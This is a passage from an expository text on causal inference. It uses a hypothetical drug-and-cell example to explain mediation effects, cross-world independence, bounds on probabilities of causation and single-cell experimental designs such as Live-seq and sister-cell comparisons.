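Suppose also that nothing confounds M and death within each arm of the original trial, so cells with naturally high M die at the same rate as cells whose M the experimenter has raised. The overall death rates are then 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20% without the drug and 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 75% = 60% with it, as before.

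"What does the drug do if M is held fixed?" is a rung 2 question. If $Y_{x,m}$ is a cell's outcome when the experimenter sets the drug to $x$ and M to $m$, then the drug's effect at a fixed $m$, called the controlled direct effect, is the average of $Y_{1,m} - Y_{0,m}$. Here it is 5 percentage points with M held low and 25 with M held high.

These two numbers do not reveal what share of the 40-point effect passes through M. To answer that, one would like to give each cell the drug but keep its M at the level it would have had without the drug. Let $M_x$ be the level of M that a cell would have under treatment $x$. The outcome is then $Y_{1,M_0}$, and the total effect splits into two parts:

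$$E[Y_1 - Y_0] = \underbrace{E[Y_{1,M_1} - Y_{1,M_0}]}_{\text{natural indirect effect}} + \underbrace{E[Y_{1,M_0} - Y_{0,M_0}]}_{\text{natural direct effect}}$$

The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the drug is present throughout and only M shifts from its untreated to its treated level. The direct effect is the drug's effect on the outcome while M stays at its untreated level.

$Y_{1,M_0}$ is a nested outcome, because it contains one counterfactual inside another. A cell must have the drug for $Y$ and not have it for $M$. To calculate how often such cells die, one needs the joint distribution

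$$P(Y_{1,M_0}=1) = \sum_m P(Y_{1,m}=1,\; M_0=m)$$

which belongs to rung 3. Experiments give $P(Y_{1,m}=1)$ in cells with the drug and $P(M_0=m)$ in cells without it, but not how often the two occur in the same cell.

The usual solution is to assume that they are independent. Then one can multiply them:

$$P(Y_{1,M_0}=1) = 0.75 \times 0.15 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.30$$

The direct effect is 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points and the indirect effect is 60 − 30 = 30, so 75% of the drug's effect passes through M.

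Even this answer depends on how the total is split. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) describes a second split, in which M shifts while the drug is absent. Under the same assumption, 40% of cells would die without the drug if their M were at its treated level (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50%). In this split, 20 points pass through M and 20 do not, so the share through M is 50%. The two splits differ because the drug does more harm when M is high. Some deaths require both the drug and high M, and the choice of split determines which route they are assigned to.

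### An assumption that no experiment tests

The assumption behind the multiplication is called cross-world independence. For every level $m$ and any two different treatments $x$ and $x'$,

$$Y_{x,m} \perp\!\!\!\perp M_{x'}$$

where the symbol means "is independent of". In the dish, a cell's level of M without the drug must give no clue to how the cell would fare with the drug and M set to $m$. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes it as the missing link between two sets of experimental results, those from setting both treatment and mediator and those from setting treatment alone.

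Randomising the drug and M ensures that the other assumptions in the calculation hold, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure this one. Three invented populations show why. In each, a cell's level of M on the drug is unrelated to the level it would have had without the drug.

| | Independent | Adapted | Sensitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cells whose M would be high without the drug (25%)* | | | |
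| Die on the drug with M held high | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Die on the drug with M held low | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| *Cells whose M would be low without the drug (75%)* | | | |
| Die on the drug with M held high | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| Die on the drug with M held low | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| *All cells* | | | |
| Die on the drug with M at its untreated level | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Direct effect (percentage points) | +10 | −20 | +20 |
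| Effect through M (percentage points) | +30 | +60 | +20 |
| Share through M | 75% | 150% | 50% |

In the adapted population, cells used to a high level of M come to depend on it and survive the drug only when M is high. The other cells die on the drug whenever M is high. If every cell kept its untreated level of M, the drug would kill none of them and would save the 20% that die untreated, so the share of the drug's effect that goes through M exceeds 100%. In the sensitised population, cells with a naturally high level of M are the most vulnerable to the drug.

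All three populations give the same results in every experiment on the drug, M and death. When cells get the drug, 75% die if M is held high and 15% die if M is held low. The populations also have the same death rates without the drug, the same levels of M in each arm, and the same death rates at each level of M. They differ in how a cell's M in one condition relates to its fate in another, and no cell is ever in both conditions.

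Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, construct a case of this kind. Someone who used Pearl's model would get the natural direct effect wrong but predict every experiment on the variables correctly, so no such experiment could reveal the mistake. They also derive the range of answers that the data allow. For the dish, the death rate on the drug with M at its untreated level must lie between 0% and 40%, so the adapted and sensitised populations are the two extremes.

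Researchers can assume cross-world independence without realising it. In the version of Pearl's model that mediation analysis usually relies on, each variable has its own background factors, which are independent of the other variables' factors. $M_0$ then depends only on the factors for M, and $Y_{1,m}$ only on the factors for death, so the two are independent. James Robins's rival model uses the same diagram and makes the same predictions about experiments, but it assumes independence only within a single condition. A scientist who draws the diagram with no hidden common cause of M and death therefore assumes cross-world independence under Pearl's model but not under Robins's.

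Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show how this assumption might fail in medicine. Knee replacement improves quality of life, perhaps partly by letting patients walk faster. Suppose a hypothetical genetic marker damages knees and also slows wound healing. Without surgery, carriers walk more slowly. Surgery removes this difference, but carriers have worse scars, which lower their quality of life. The marker affects walking speed only without surgery and quality of life only with it. It therefore doesn't confound the two within either group of patients, and a careful check for ordinary confounding would not reveal the problem.

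Andrews and Didelez simulated 327,680 versions of this example. With a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the standard formula was wrong by at most 4 percentage points in the settings they thought realistic. But in one case the true direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7. The data alone were consistent with any effect from −42 to +57 points. With a continuous measure, the error could reach about three standard deviations of the outcome's random variation.

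A more common problem in cells is that a drug usually changes many proteins at once, and some of them may affect both M and survival. Suppose L is one of these proteins. Its levels with and without the drug depend on the same background factors, so L links $Y_{1,m}$ to $M_0$. Cross-world independence then fails, even in Pearl's model and even if the researcher measures L. The calculation is still possible under stronger assumptions, such as a linear model in which the drug changes L by the same amount in every cell.

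### Replacing the question with one that experiments can answer

An experimenter can give all the cells the drug and set M high in a random quarter of them, the fraction with high M without the drug, instead of giving each cell the M it would have had. In all three populations 30% of the cells die, so the result is on rung 2. Researchers call effects defined this way interventional effects. Nabi and Benkeser point out that these effects describe what would happen under a policy that replaced one distribution of M with another, and may not describe how the treatment works. In the adapted population, for example, 30% of cells on the drug die when M is set at random, but none die when each cell keeps its own untreated level.

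Robins and Richardson add variables. Suppose the drug molecule has two parts, one that acts on cells only by raising M and one that does all the other harm. A chemist could make a version without the part that raises M and randomise cells to receive it. M would stay at its untreated level and everything else would happen as with the full drug, so the death rate would be that of $Y_{1,M_0}$, which is 30%, 0% or 40% depending on the population. The question is on rung 3 when the only variables are the drug, M and death, but moves to rung 2 once the two parts are separate variables.

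This works only if the drug divides in that way. Nabi and Benkeser consider this assumption reasonable in some carefully engineered cases, such as vaccines in which one ingredient produces immunity and another causes the side effects, but more contentious for other treatments. Robins and Richardson think it is useful to try to describe the separate treatments, because researchers who do so sometimes find a practical experiment and sometimes realise how far-fetched the intervention is.

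Researchers can also look for something measurable that reveals $M_0$. Nabi and Benkeser imagine a vaccine that may cause myocarditis, a heart condition that infection, the mediator, can also cause. Suppose a marker present before vaccination identifies exactly those people who would be infected if unvaccinated, and nobody without it is ever infected. The marker then equals $M_0$, and the nested outcome becomes an average of ordinary experimental results in people with and without the marker. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers exist in most settings. In the dish, if M would have stayed constant without the drug, the experimenter could measure it in each living cell before treatment, then give the drug and hold each cell's M at its measured level.

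### Does "mechanistic" mean rung 3?

There is a serious argument that the difference between the adapted and sensitised populations is part of the drug's mechanism. The drug's effects other than raising M protect cells in one population and kill them in the other, which would matter a great deal to a chemist deciding whether to remove the part that raises M. All experiments on the three variables give the same results in both populations, so anyone who counts this difference as part of the mechanism must accept that such experiments cannot establish the whole mechanism. Van der Laan and Petersen (2004), in *Estimation of Direct and Indirect Causal Effects in Longitudinal Studies*, likewise say that splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts is often relevant to "mechanistic understanding".

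But by that standard, much of what biologists call mechanism would not count. The account of the lactose system gives the parts and their order, predicts what happens when any of them is broken, and rests on comparisons between cultures. Woodward (2011), in *Mechanisms revisited*, argues that information about what makes a difference, organised in space and time, captures much of what people want from a mechanism. This view does not require comparing what one bacterium did with what the same bacterium would have done under other conditions.

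Biologists also study the parts of a mechanism directly. They work out a protein's shape, measure how tightly a drug binds to it, or time a reaction between purified molecules in a test tube. This evidence can help because it concerns variables other than those in the trial. Splitting the drug into two parts helped in the same way, by adding detail that an experiment on the whole drug could not reveal.

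If we fully knew the mechanism, there would be no dispute, because we could answer questions on every rung with a complete model. But a correct pathway diagram contains much less information than a complete model. All three populations in the mediation example fit the same diagram, with arrows from the drug to M, from M to death, and from the drug to death.

A less complete account of a mechanism is sometimes enough to answer a counterfactual question about a single cell. Machamer and colleagues give the example of changing one DNA base so that the cell makes a protein that binds more tightly. If cells of a given kind read the DNA in the same way almost without exception, then what happens in cells with the altered base is also what would have happened in this cell. But whether a tumour cell dies on the drug varies from cell to cell, so we cannot infer from the pathway alone whether a particular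 cell would have died.

Partial knowledge of a mechanism can supply the assumption that a rung 3 answer needs. Biochemists could justify assuming that a drug saves no cell if they found that it binds to only one protein, and that blocking this protein does nothing except remove a defence against death. They could reach this conclusion without observing the same cell both with and without the drug. But the conclusion depends heavily on the drug having no other target, because a second action might protect a few cells.

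## What assumptions and bounds can recover

If the drug also protected a few cells, the share of deaths it caused would change. The trial's two death rates confine this share, called the probability of necessity, to a range but do not fix its exact value. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived this range for a binary treatment and outcome, and showed how it narrows as researchers add data or assumptions.

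### From two death rates to a range

Let $p_1$ be the death rate with the drug, $p_0$ the death rate without it, and $k$ the share of cells that die only with the drug. Every cell that dies with the drug either dies only with the drug or dies either way, so $k$ equals $p_1$ minus the share that die either way. That share is at most $p_0$, so $k$ is at least $p_1 - p_0$. At the other end, $k$ cannot exceed $p_1$, because all these cells die with the drug, or $1 - p_0$, because they all survive without it. So

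$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; k \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

In the dish, $k$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and dividing by $p_1$ gives the earlier range of 2/3 to 1 for the probability of necessity. The nested and opposed populations have probabilities at the two ends of this range, so the bounds are sharp, meaning that they can't be narrowed without more data or another assumption.

Tian and Pearl found their bounds by linear programming. They treated the share of each possible kind of individual as an unknown, wrote each piece of data as an equation, and computed the smallest and largest values that the equations allowed for the quantity they wanted.

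When the drug raises the death rate, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR = p_1/p_0$ is the relative risk. The relative risk in the dish is 3. Courts have often held a manufacturer responsible only if the relative risk exceeds 2, because the product then more likely than not caused the harm. Tian and Pearl agree that a relative risk above 2 puts the probability of necessity above one half if nothing confounds the exposure, but a smaller relative risk does not imply that the probability is below one half. If 30% of people fell ill without a drug and 40% with it, the relative risk would be 1.33, and the probability of necessity could be anything from 25% to 100%.

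Measurements made before treatment can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) computes the bounds within each group of similar individuals and then combines them. Suppose an experimenter could recognise the primed cells from the earlier example, which make up half the dish. They die 40% of the time without the drug and 80% with it, so between 40% and 60% of them die only with the drug. Unprimed cells never die without the drug and die 40% of the time with it, so exactly 40% of them die only with the drug. Averaging the two groups gives a range of 40% to 50%, and the probability of necessity now lies between 67% and 83%. The lower end would also have moved if the drug had raised the death rate in one group and lowered it in the other.

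### Assuming that the drug saves no cell

Monotonicity, which epidemiologists often call "no prevention", is the assumption that the drug never saves a cell. Under this assumption, only the nested population fits the trial, which reduces the range to a single number. $k$ is then 0.4 and the probability of necessity is 2/3, the lowest values that the trial allows.

If the drug saves a share $s$ of the cells, it must kill a share $0.4 + s$ to produce the same death rates, and the probability of necessity is $(0.4 + s)/0.6$. Saving 3% of cells raises it to 72%, and saving 10% raises it to 83%. A few protected cells therefore make the estimate of two thirds only slightly too low. Because the error is always in that direction, someone who doubts monotonicity can still use two thirds as a minimum.

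VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, call monotonicity a strong assumption because it must hold for every individual, not just on average, whatever other interventions accompany the treatment. A known mechanism sometimes supports it. In the lactose system, for example, breaking the repressor gene cannot stop a bacterium from making the enzyme, because the repressor acts on the enzyme gene only by blocking it.

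A drug that halts cell division is a worse candidate, since it might kill one cell and spare another that would have died while dividing. Feedback causes similar trouble, because knocking down a gene may raise a protein's level in some cells and lower it in others, depending on the state of the loop at the time. The length of the experiment also matters, because a drug that delays some deaths until after the final count counts as having saved those cells, even if it kills them a day later.

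### Adding records to a trial

A trial cannot confirm monotonicity, but a trial and observational records together can sometimes refute it. Together they can also determine some rung 3 quantities exactly.

In the hospital example, a trial would show that 25% of patients survive if everyone gets the drug and 40% if nobody does. In the records, 21.5% of all patients got the drug and survived, and 22.7% went without it and survived. Subtracting the records from the trial results fills in the rest of this table, in which every figure is a share of all patients:

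| | Patients who got the drug (29%) | Patients who did not (71%) |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with the drug | 21.5% | 3.5% |
| Survive without the drug | 17.3% | 22.7% |

The 3.5% corresponds to the earlier result that about 5% of the untreated patients would have survived on the drug. By the same reasoning, about 60% of the treated patients would have survived without it. These estimates assume only consistency and a trial population that matches the one in the records, and nothing about how the drug works.

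As with the dish, we now know two survival rates in each column but not how they pair up. Patients who got the drug and were saved by it make up between 4.2% (21.5 − 17.3) and 11.7% (29 − 17.3) of all patients. Patients who did not get the drug but would have been saved by it make up between 0% and 3.5% of all patients. In total, the drug would save between 4.2% and 15.2% of patients. The trial alone would allow anything from 0% to 25%, and the model's functions give 7.5%. The combined data also imply that the drug would have saved between 0% and 7.2% of the untreated patients who died, compared with 2.2% from the functions.

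So the drug does harm on average but certainly saves some patients. Tian and Pearl use this kind of result to test monotonicity, which here is the assumption that the drug never saves anyone. Under that assumption, prescribing it to some patients could not reduce deaths, but 55.8% of patients died when doctors chose who got it, and 60% would have died if nobody had received it. If a scientist is sure on theoretical grounds that a treatment cannot protect anyone, a failed test suggests that the trial and the records cover different populations.

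Hospital records add information to a trial only when something confounds the treatment in those records. If a hospital assigned the drug by lottery, its records would only repeat the trial's information, as Shu and Li (2026) point out in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*.

Tian and Pearl give an invented lawsuit in which the records are decisive. Mr. A chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 without it. From the trial alone, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 12.5% to 100%. The records cover equal numbers of people who chose the drug and who avoided it. Of those who chose it, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it.

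The trial implies that 1.4% of the whole population would die without the drug. The people who avoided the drug make up half the population, and 2.8% of them died, which accounts for the full 1.4%. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug certainly killed Mr. A.

Tian and Pearl say that they contrived these numbers and that the conclusion ignores sampling error. The conclusion is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. If 15 people in 1,000 had died without the drug in the trial instead of 14, the same formula would allow any probability of necessity from 0% to 100%. A real court would need enormous samples, or a case less sensitive to such changes, before it could rely on this kind of argument.

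### The share of cases that an exposure caused

Epidemiologists often report $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$, which equals 2/3 in the dish, under names such as "attributable fraction". It counts only excess cases, so it can be smaller than the etiologic fraction, the share of exposed cases that the exposure caused. Tian and Pearl consider these names misleading because the formula uses only frequencies. The formula gives the probability of necessity if nothing confounds the exposure and the exposure never protects anyone, but they note that epidemiologists seldom state these conditions.

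When the exposure is confounded, the formula needs a correction even under monotonicity. In the lawsuit, people who chose the drug died one fourteenth as often as people who avoided it, so the excess fraction in the records is −13. The correction adds 14, so the probability of necessity is again 1.

Robins and Greenland argued in 1989 that epidemiological data do not determine the probability of causation, even without confounding, because that probability depends on how the exposure acts on individual risk. In the earlier dish example, assuming chance acted independently under each condition, the probability of causation was 80% if every cell had the same risks and 73% if half the cells were primed.

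Counting deaths at a fixed time can also hide a drug's effect on when cells die. Suppose the cells that die either way would die after 20 hours without the drug but after 3 hours with it. If we count deaths only at 24 hours, we would classify these as not caused by the drug, even though it hastened all of them. In the nested population, the drug would then have contributed to every death, but the excess fraction would still be two thirds. Epidemiologists who follow people into old age face the same problem, because an exposure that makes a disease start ten years earlier may add few cases by the end of follow-up.

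### Proving that two mutations act together

Some results prove a claim about individual cells without any assumption about pairing. The earlier example of redundant genes left open whether two genes back each other up within a single cell. Suppose 5% of normal cells die during an experiment, along with 20% of those that lack gene A, 15% of those that lack gene B, and 70% of those that lack both.

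Each cell has four potential outcomes, one for each condition. A cell that would die without both genes either dies in that condition only or also dies in at least one of the other three. The cells that die in at least one of the other three make up at most 20% + 15% + 5% = 40% of the population, and less if some of them die in more than one. So at least 70% − 40% = 30% of cells die only when they lack both genes:

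$$P(\text{dies only without both}) \;\ge\; p_{AB} - p_A - p_B - p_0$$

Here $p_0$ is the death rate of normal cells. The claim is on rung 3 because it concerns one cell under four conditions, but the evidence is four death rates from separate groups of cells. As with the drug that kills more cells than it saves, experiments can prove that individuals of a certain kind exist without determining how many.

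VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, gave the first conditions of this sort that do not assume monotonicity. For two genes, their condition subtracts only the death rates of the single mutants from that of the double mutant. If 70% exceeds 20% + 15%, some cells would die if they lost both genes but survive losing either one. Such a cell might, oddly, also die with both genes intact. If the difference is still positive after subtracting the death rate of normal cells as well, some cells die only when they lose both genes, a pattern geneticists call compositional epistasis. VanderWeele and Richardson prove a general version of this stronger condition for any number of factors.

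Monotonicity makes the test more powerful. If losing a gene never saves a cell, every cell that dies with both genes intact also dies when either gene is lost. Subtracting both single-knockout death rates therefore removes these cells twice. Adding their 5% back once gives 70% − 20% − 15% + 5%, so at least 40% of cells die only when both genes are lost.

The test can show that some cells die only when both genes are missing, but it can't show that none do. If only 35% of the double mutants died, the share of such cells could be anything from 0% to 35%. The argument assumes that each cell has a definite outcome in every condition. If each cell instead has a probability of dying in each condition, a positive result still implies that some cells' risk with both genes missing exceeds the sum of their risks in the other three conditions.

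Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, study lung cancer in people who smoked and had contact with asbestos. There are 16 possible kinds of person, depending on whether someone would get cancer under each combination of the two exposures. Assuming that neither exposure ever prevents cancer leaves six kinds, but the disease rates still do not determine how common each is. They therefore add a parametric model and data on a second outcome. They estimate that 71% of the cancers in this group required both exposures, 14% required only smoking, and 8% required only asbestos. Either exposure alone would have caused 4%, and 3% would have occurred without either.

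To check how much this conclusion depends on the assumptions, we can work back from these shares to the disease rates they imply. With monotonicity but no second outcome, 67% to 79% of the cancers required both exposures. Without monotonicity, the subtraction used for the two genes still gives at least 61%. Most of these cancers therefore needed both exposures under any of these sets of assumptions, provided that nothing confounds the exposures.

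Other data support weaker conclusions. VanderWeele and Richardson discuss a study of smoking, variants of two genes (*NAT1* and *NAT2*) and bladder cancer, with 215 patients and 191 controls. Compared with non-smokers who had neither variant, the odds of cancer were 6.3 times as high in smokers with both variants, 2.6 and 3.4 times as high in the two groups of smokers with only one variant, and 1.3 times as high in non-smokers with both. Because bladder cancer is rare, these odds ratios approximate relative risks.

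Proving that some cancers needed all three factors would require the 6.3 to exceed the sum of the other three ratios, which is 7.3. If none of the factors ever protects against cancer (monotonicity), we can add back the ratios for smoking alone (2.8) and the *NAT1* variant alone (1.1), because the subtraction counts those cases twice. The difference is then positive, at 2.9. But the 95% confidence interval for the 6.3 runs from 2.0 to 20.3, so the study is too small to settle the question even under monotonicity.

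### Which counterfactuals follow from experiments and a diagram

The calculation for the untreated patients works because there are only two treatments. Suppose the hospital also offered a low dose, and that 20% of patients got it and 51% got nothing. We can still find by subtraction that 3.5% of all patients missed the full dose and would have survived on it, but not how many of them got the low dose and how many got nothing. Among those who got nothing, the share who would have survived on the full dose could be anywhere from 0% to 6.9%.

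According to Shpitser and Pearl, a causal diagram with the right structure resolves this. Suppose the dose affects survival only through the level of the drug in the blood, and no hidden factor links that level to the patient's dose or to survival. One experiment sets the dose $x$ and measures the level $W$. Another sets the level directly and records the dose $x'$ that each patient would otherwise have taken. Then

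$$P(Y_x = 1 \mid x') = \sum_w P(Y_w = 1 \mid x')\, P(W_x = w)$$

The formula takes survival at each blood level among patients who would have taken $x'$ and weights it by how often dose $x$ produces that level.

Shpitser and Pearl's general procedure covers any counterfactual question about a diagram without loops. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Draw a copy of the diagram for each condition that the question mentions, and connect all the copies to the same background factors.
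2. Merge copies of a variable that must have the same value in two conditions. A patient's blood pressure before treatment, for example, does not depend on the treatment. If the question requires merged copies to differ, the probability is zero.
3. Divide the remaining variables into groups linked by hidden common causes. Each group contributes a separate factor to the answer.
4. In each group, look for a direct cause that has two conflicting values, because the question sets it differently in two conditions or sets it to one value and observes another. If there is none, a single experiment supplies that group's factor. If there is one, no formula exists.

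The question about the dead cell fails at the last step. The cell's outcomes with and without the drug share the background factors $U_Y$, so they belong to one group, but the drug has a different value for each outcome. Shpitser and Pearl prove that the procedure fails only when the diagram and experiments do not determine the answer. For each kind of failure, they construct two models that have the same diagram and agree on every experiment but give different answers. The main construction resembles the inert and reversing models, since the outcomes depend on the treatment in one model but not in the other.

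Knowing the form of the functions, which a diagram leaves out, can let experiments determine more counterfactuals. Shpitser and Pearl note that in a linear model, experiments determine every counterfactual. If a drug raises a protein by the same amount $\beta$ in every cell, a trial gives $\beta$ as the difference between the treated and untreated averages, and a treated cell with level $y$ would have had $y - \beta$ without the drug. Assuming a constant effect is much stronger than assuming monotonicity, which allows the size of the effect to vary. Shpitser and Pearl leave open which features of linearity a model could lack while experiments still determine every counterfactual.

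### More treatments, and which experiment to run

With more than two treatments or outcomes, the range is harder to calculate. Tian and Pearl's linear program needs a separate unknown for each combination of the treatment an individual received and the way that individual would respond to every treatment. For ten treatments and ten outcomes, that is 100 billion unknowns. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) replaces the program with formulas. Shu and Li prove that formulas of this kind are sharp for any number of treatments and outcomes, meaning that no other method can give a narrower range from the same data.

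Trial data alone can give informative bounds. Suppose three drugs kill 80%, 90% and 95% of the cells in separate dishes. At most 20% + 10% + 5% = 35% of cells would survive at least one of the drugs, so at least 65% would die whichever drug they got. At most 80% would, because the first drug kills only 80%.

If the range is too wide to be useful, a researcher can look for the experiment that would narrow it most. Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, compare experiments by the widest range each could leave. In their example, a hidden factor confounds a treatment and an outcome, and the question is what share of people would have the outcome only with the treatment. Records alone leave a range from 0% to 60%. Measuring the outcome only under treatment, or only without it, guarantees a range no wider than 50 percentage points. Doing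 both guarantees a range no wider than 40 points.

If 80% of a population would have an outcome with a treatment and 40% would have it without the treatment, then between 40% and 60% would have it only with the treatment.

Finding the best set of experiments within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Maringgele and Etesami therefore use the causal diagram to discard experiments that cannot guarantee any improvement. In random diagrams and 11 standard test networks, this removed an average of 50% to 88% of the candidates.

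They also let an analyst choose between making an assumption and running an experiment. The analyst can assign monotonicity a penalty that reflects how hard it is to defend, and compare that with the cost of another trial. In their example with the hidden factor, running both experiments and assuming monotonicity would reduce the range to a single number.

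## Experiments on near-copies of the same cell

The bounds in the last section come from data with one outcome per cell. Some biologists have tried to collect better data, either by measuring one cell twice or by giving different treatments to nearly identical cells. None of these designs can show the same cell both with and without a drug. Several rely instead on an assumption about how alike two cells are, which experimenters can partly test.

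### Why sequencing kills the cell

To read a cell's RNA, a laboratory normally breaks the cell open with a detergent, captures the RNA on short strands of DNA, and uses enzymes to copy it into DNA for sequencing. A mammalian cell contains between 1 and 50 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of RNA in total, according to Chen, Guillaume-Gentil and colleagues (2022), *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells*. Because breaking the cell open destroys it, an experimenter cannot use this method to measure the same cell's RNA both before and after adding a drug. Perturb-seq, which switches genes off or on in many cells and reads each cell's RNA once, therefore compares different cells.

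Sequencing destroys the cell, but this obstacle is separate from the one that makes rung 3 questions hard. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether cells with a high level of some RNA before treatment are more likely to survive a drug. This is a rung 2 question, because the RNA level and survival belong to one history of one cell. Sequencing still prevents a direct answer, because a cell sequenced before treatment can't then be treated. A measurement that left the cell alive would solve that problem, but it would not show whether a cell that died on the drug would have lived without it, because that cell has no untreated history to measure.

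After an experiment, computer programs can match treated cells to untreated cells that resemble them. The designs below build the matching into the experiment.

### Sampling a living cell before and after

Live-seq samples living cells with a hollow probe that pierces the membrane and draws out an average of about 1.1 picolitres of fluid. A solution already inside the probe protects the RNA from enzymes that would break it down. The standard chemistry recovered almost nothing from 2 picograms of RNA, so Chen and colleagues improved it until it worked with 1 picogram. They detected about 4,100 genes per sample, compared with about 8,300 in whole cells. Half of the sequenced samples (294 of 588) met their quality criteria.

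The team then took fluid from 24 mouse macrophages, a type of immune cell, added a bacterial molecule called LPS that triggers an immune response, and sampled the same cells again. Only four cells gave two usable samples, because about 40% of samples are usable at each round. The team also sampled 44 fat-precursor cells before and two days after adding a chemical mixture that turns them into fat cells, and got eight usable pairs. The work is slow, at four or five extractions an hour.

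Losing fluid seems to do the cells little lasting harm. Macrophages regained their volume within 100 to 320 minutes, and in a line of fat-precursor cells the team found only 12 genes whose activity differed one or four hours after sampling.

A cell's first reading, taken before treatment, can differ from what the second reading would have been without treatment. In the same experiments, macrophages left alone grew steadily, while macrophages given LPS stopped growing. Someone who measured a cell's volume just before LPS and again some hours later would find little change and might conclude that LPS does not affect volume, when in fact it prevented growth. The effect of LPS is the difference between the treated cell and the same cell at the same hour without LPS, a state that never existed.

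A before-and-after design assumes that, without the stimulus, the cell would have stayed as it was or changed by a known amount. Cells sampled twice without the stimulus would show the average change over the same period. Subtracting that average from the average change in stimulated cells gives the average effect, which an ordinary trial would also give. To get the effect on one particular cell, the experimenter must assume that this cell would have changed by exactly the average amount without the stimulus.

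Live-seq is more useful for linking a cell's starting state to its later response. In standard sequencing data, macrophages with more RNA from the gene *Nfkbia* also had more from *Tnf*, which codes for an inflammatory signal, because the protein complex NF-κB switches on both genes. Chen and colleagues sampled macrophages first, then added LPS and filmed how quickly each cell activated *Tnf*. Cells that started with more *Nfkbia* RNA responded more slowly, as one would expect, since the protein made from *Nfkbia* restrains NF-κB.

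The starting level of *Nfkbia* accounted for 60% of the variation in response speed in the Live-seq data. In a follow-up with 91 cells carrying a fluorescent marker of *Nfkbia* activity, it accounted for 11%. The first figure was probably too high, because the team had picked the strongest predictor out of many genes, although a fluorescent marker is also an imperfect measure. Even the weaker relationship could help answer a counterfactual question. In the earlier example, knowing which cells were primed to die narrowed the range for the probability of necessity, and a reading taken before treatment can identify those cells.

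*Micro and nanoscale probes for spatiotemporal cell analysis and manipulation* (Budds, Escarião and colleagues, 2026) reviews another such probe, a glass pipette with two barrels. One barrel withdraws a tiny amount of fluid from a cell, and the other injects a fluorescent tag so the experimenter can find the cell again. One group used it to follow glioblastoma (brain cancer) cells over 72 hours of chemotherapy and radiation. When a cell had divided, they sampled its descendants, so some comparisons depend on how closely a descendant resembles the original cell.

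### How alike two sisters are

A dividing cell produces two daughter cells with the same DNA and roughly equal shares of its proteins. If an experimenter treats one daughter with the drug and leaves the other untreated, they can observe an outcome under each condition.

In the running example, 60% of cells die with the drug and 20% without it, and the nested, independent and opposed populations all fit those rates. If sisters were exact copies, split pairs would identify the population in the dish, because the share of pairs in which both sisters die would differ among the three.

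Real sisters may be less alike. Suppose instead that half the cells are primed, with the same risks of death as in the earlier example (80% with the drug and 40% without it, against 40% and 0% for the rest). Sisters share this state, but chance events after division affect each of them separately. The fourth column shows the results:

| | Exact copies, nested | Exact copies, independent | Exact copies, opposed | Sisters share only the primed state |
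|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One sister on the drug, one off it* | | | | |
| Both die | 20% | 12% | 0% | 16% |
| Only the treated sister dies | 40% | 48% | 60% | 44% |
| *Both sisters on the drug* | | | | |
| Both die | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Only one dies | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The lower half of the table tests the copying assumption. If sisters on the same treatment always have the same fate, they share whatever determines it, and it was settled before they separated. If they often differ, as in the fourth column, a pair split between two treatments cannot show what one cell would have done under each.

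The fourth column still gives an answer to a counterfactual question. When the treated sister dies, the untreated one survives in 44 of 60 cases, or 73%. This matches the fresh-chance model's probability of necessity, because a sister starts in the same state and then undergoes its own chance events. But the experiment would give 73% even if the correct probability for the cell itself were 67% or 83%. Those figures assume that the same chance events would have occurred in one cell with and without the drug, and no second cell can show whether they would.

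The TRAIL experiments described earlier indicate how long sister cells remain alike. *Modeling Dynamics of Cell-to-Cell Variability in TRAIL-Induced Apoptosis Explains Fractional Killing* (2014) concludes from the near-simultaneous deaths of newborn sisters that, when experimenters block protein synthesis, a cell's state when TRAIL arrives largely determines when it dies. The property that sets the time of death appears to fluctuate over about twelve hours, so sisters treated longer after division die further apart in time.

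Spencer, Gaudet and colleagues (2009), in *Non-genetic origins of cell-to-cell variability in TRAIL-induced apoptosis*, attribute the early likeness to proteins that both daughters inherit from the mother, and the later divergence to the production of new proteins. The earlier question concerned a cell that dies because it happened not to make a burst of protective protein. When protein production is blocked, no cell can make such a burst, so an important source of chance is missing. *Fractional killing arises from cell-to-cell variability in overcoming a caspase activity threshold* notes that almost all single-cell studies of TRAIL up to that time had blocked protein production. Their support for the view that fate is largely settled in advance is therefore limited to cells that cannot make new proteins.

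Both sisters received the same TRAIL treatment in these experiments. The results show that a newborn sister is a good copy of the other, but not what would have happened to either one without TRAIL.

### Two copies of a gene in one cell

Protein production varies partly because cells differ, for example in how much protein-making machinery they have. It may also vary because of chance encounters between the few molecules at a gene. Elowitz, Levine and colleagues (2002), in *Stochastic gene expression in a single cell*, separated these two sources of variation in the bacterium *E. coli* by giving each cell two near-copies of a gene under identical control sequences, one coding for a cyan fluorescent protein and the other for a yellow one.

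Anything that affects the whole cell should raise or lower both colours together. Chance events at one gene should change one colour and leave the other alone. If $c$ and $y$ are the brightness of the two colours on a common scale, the variance splits into two parts:

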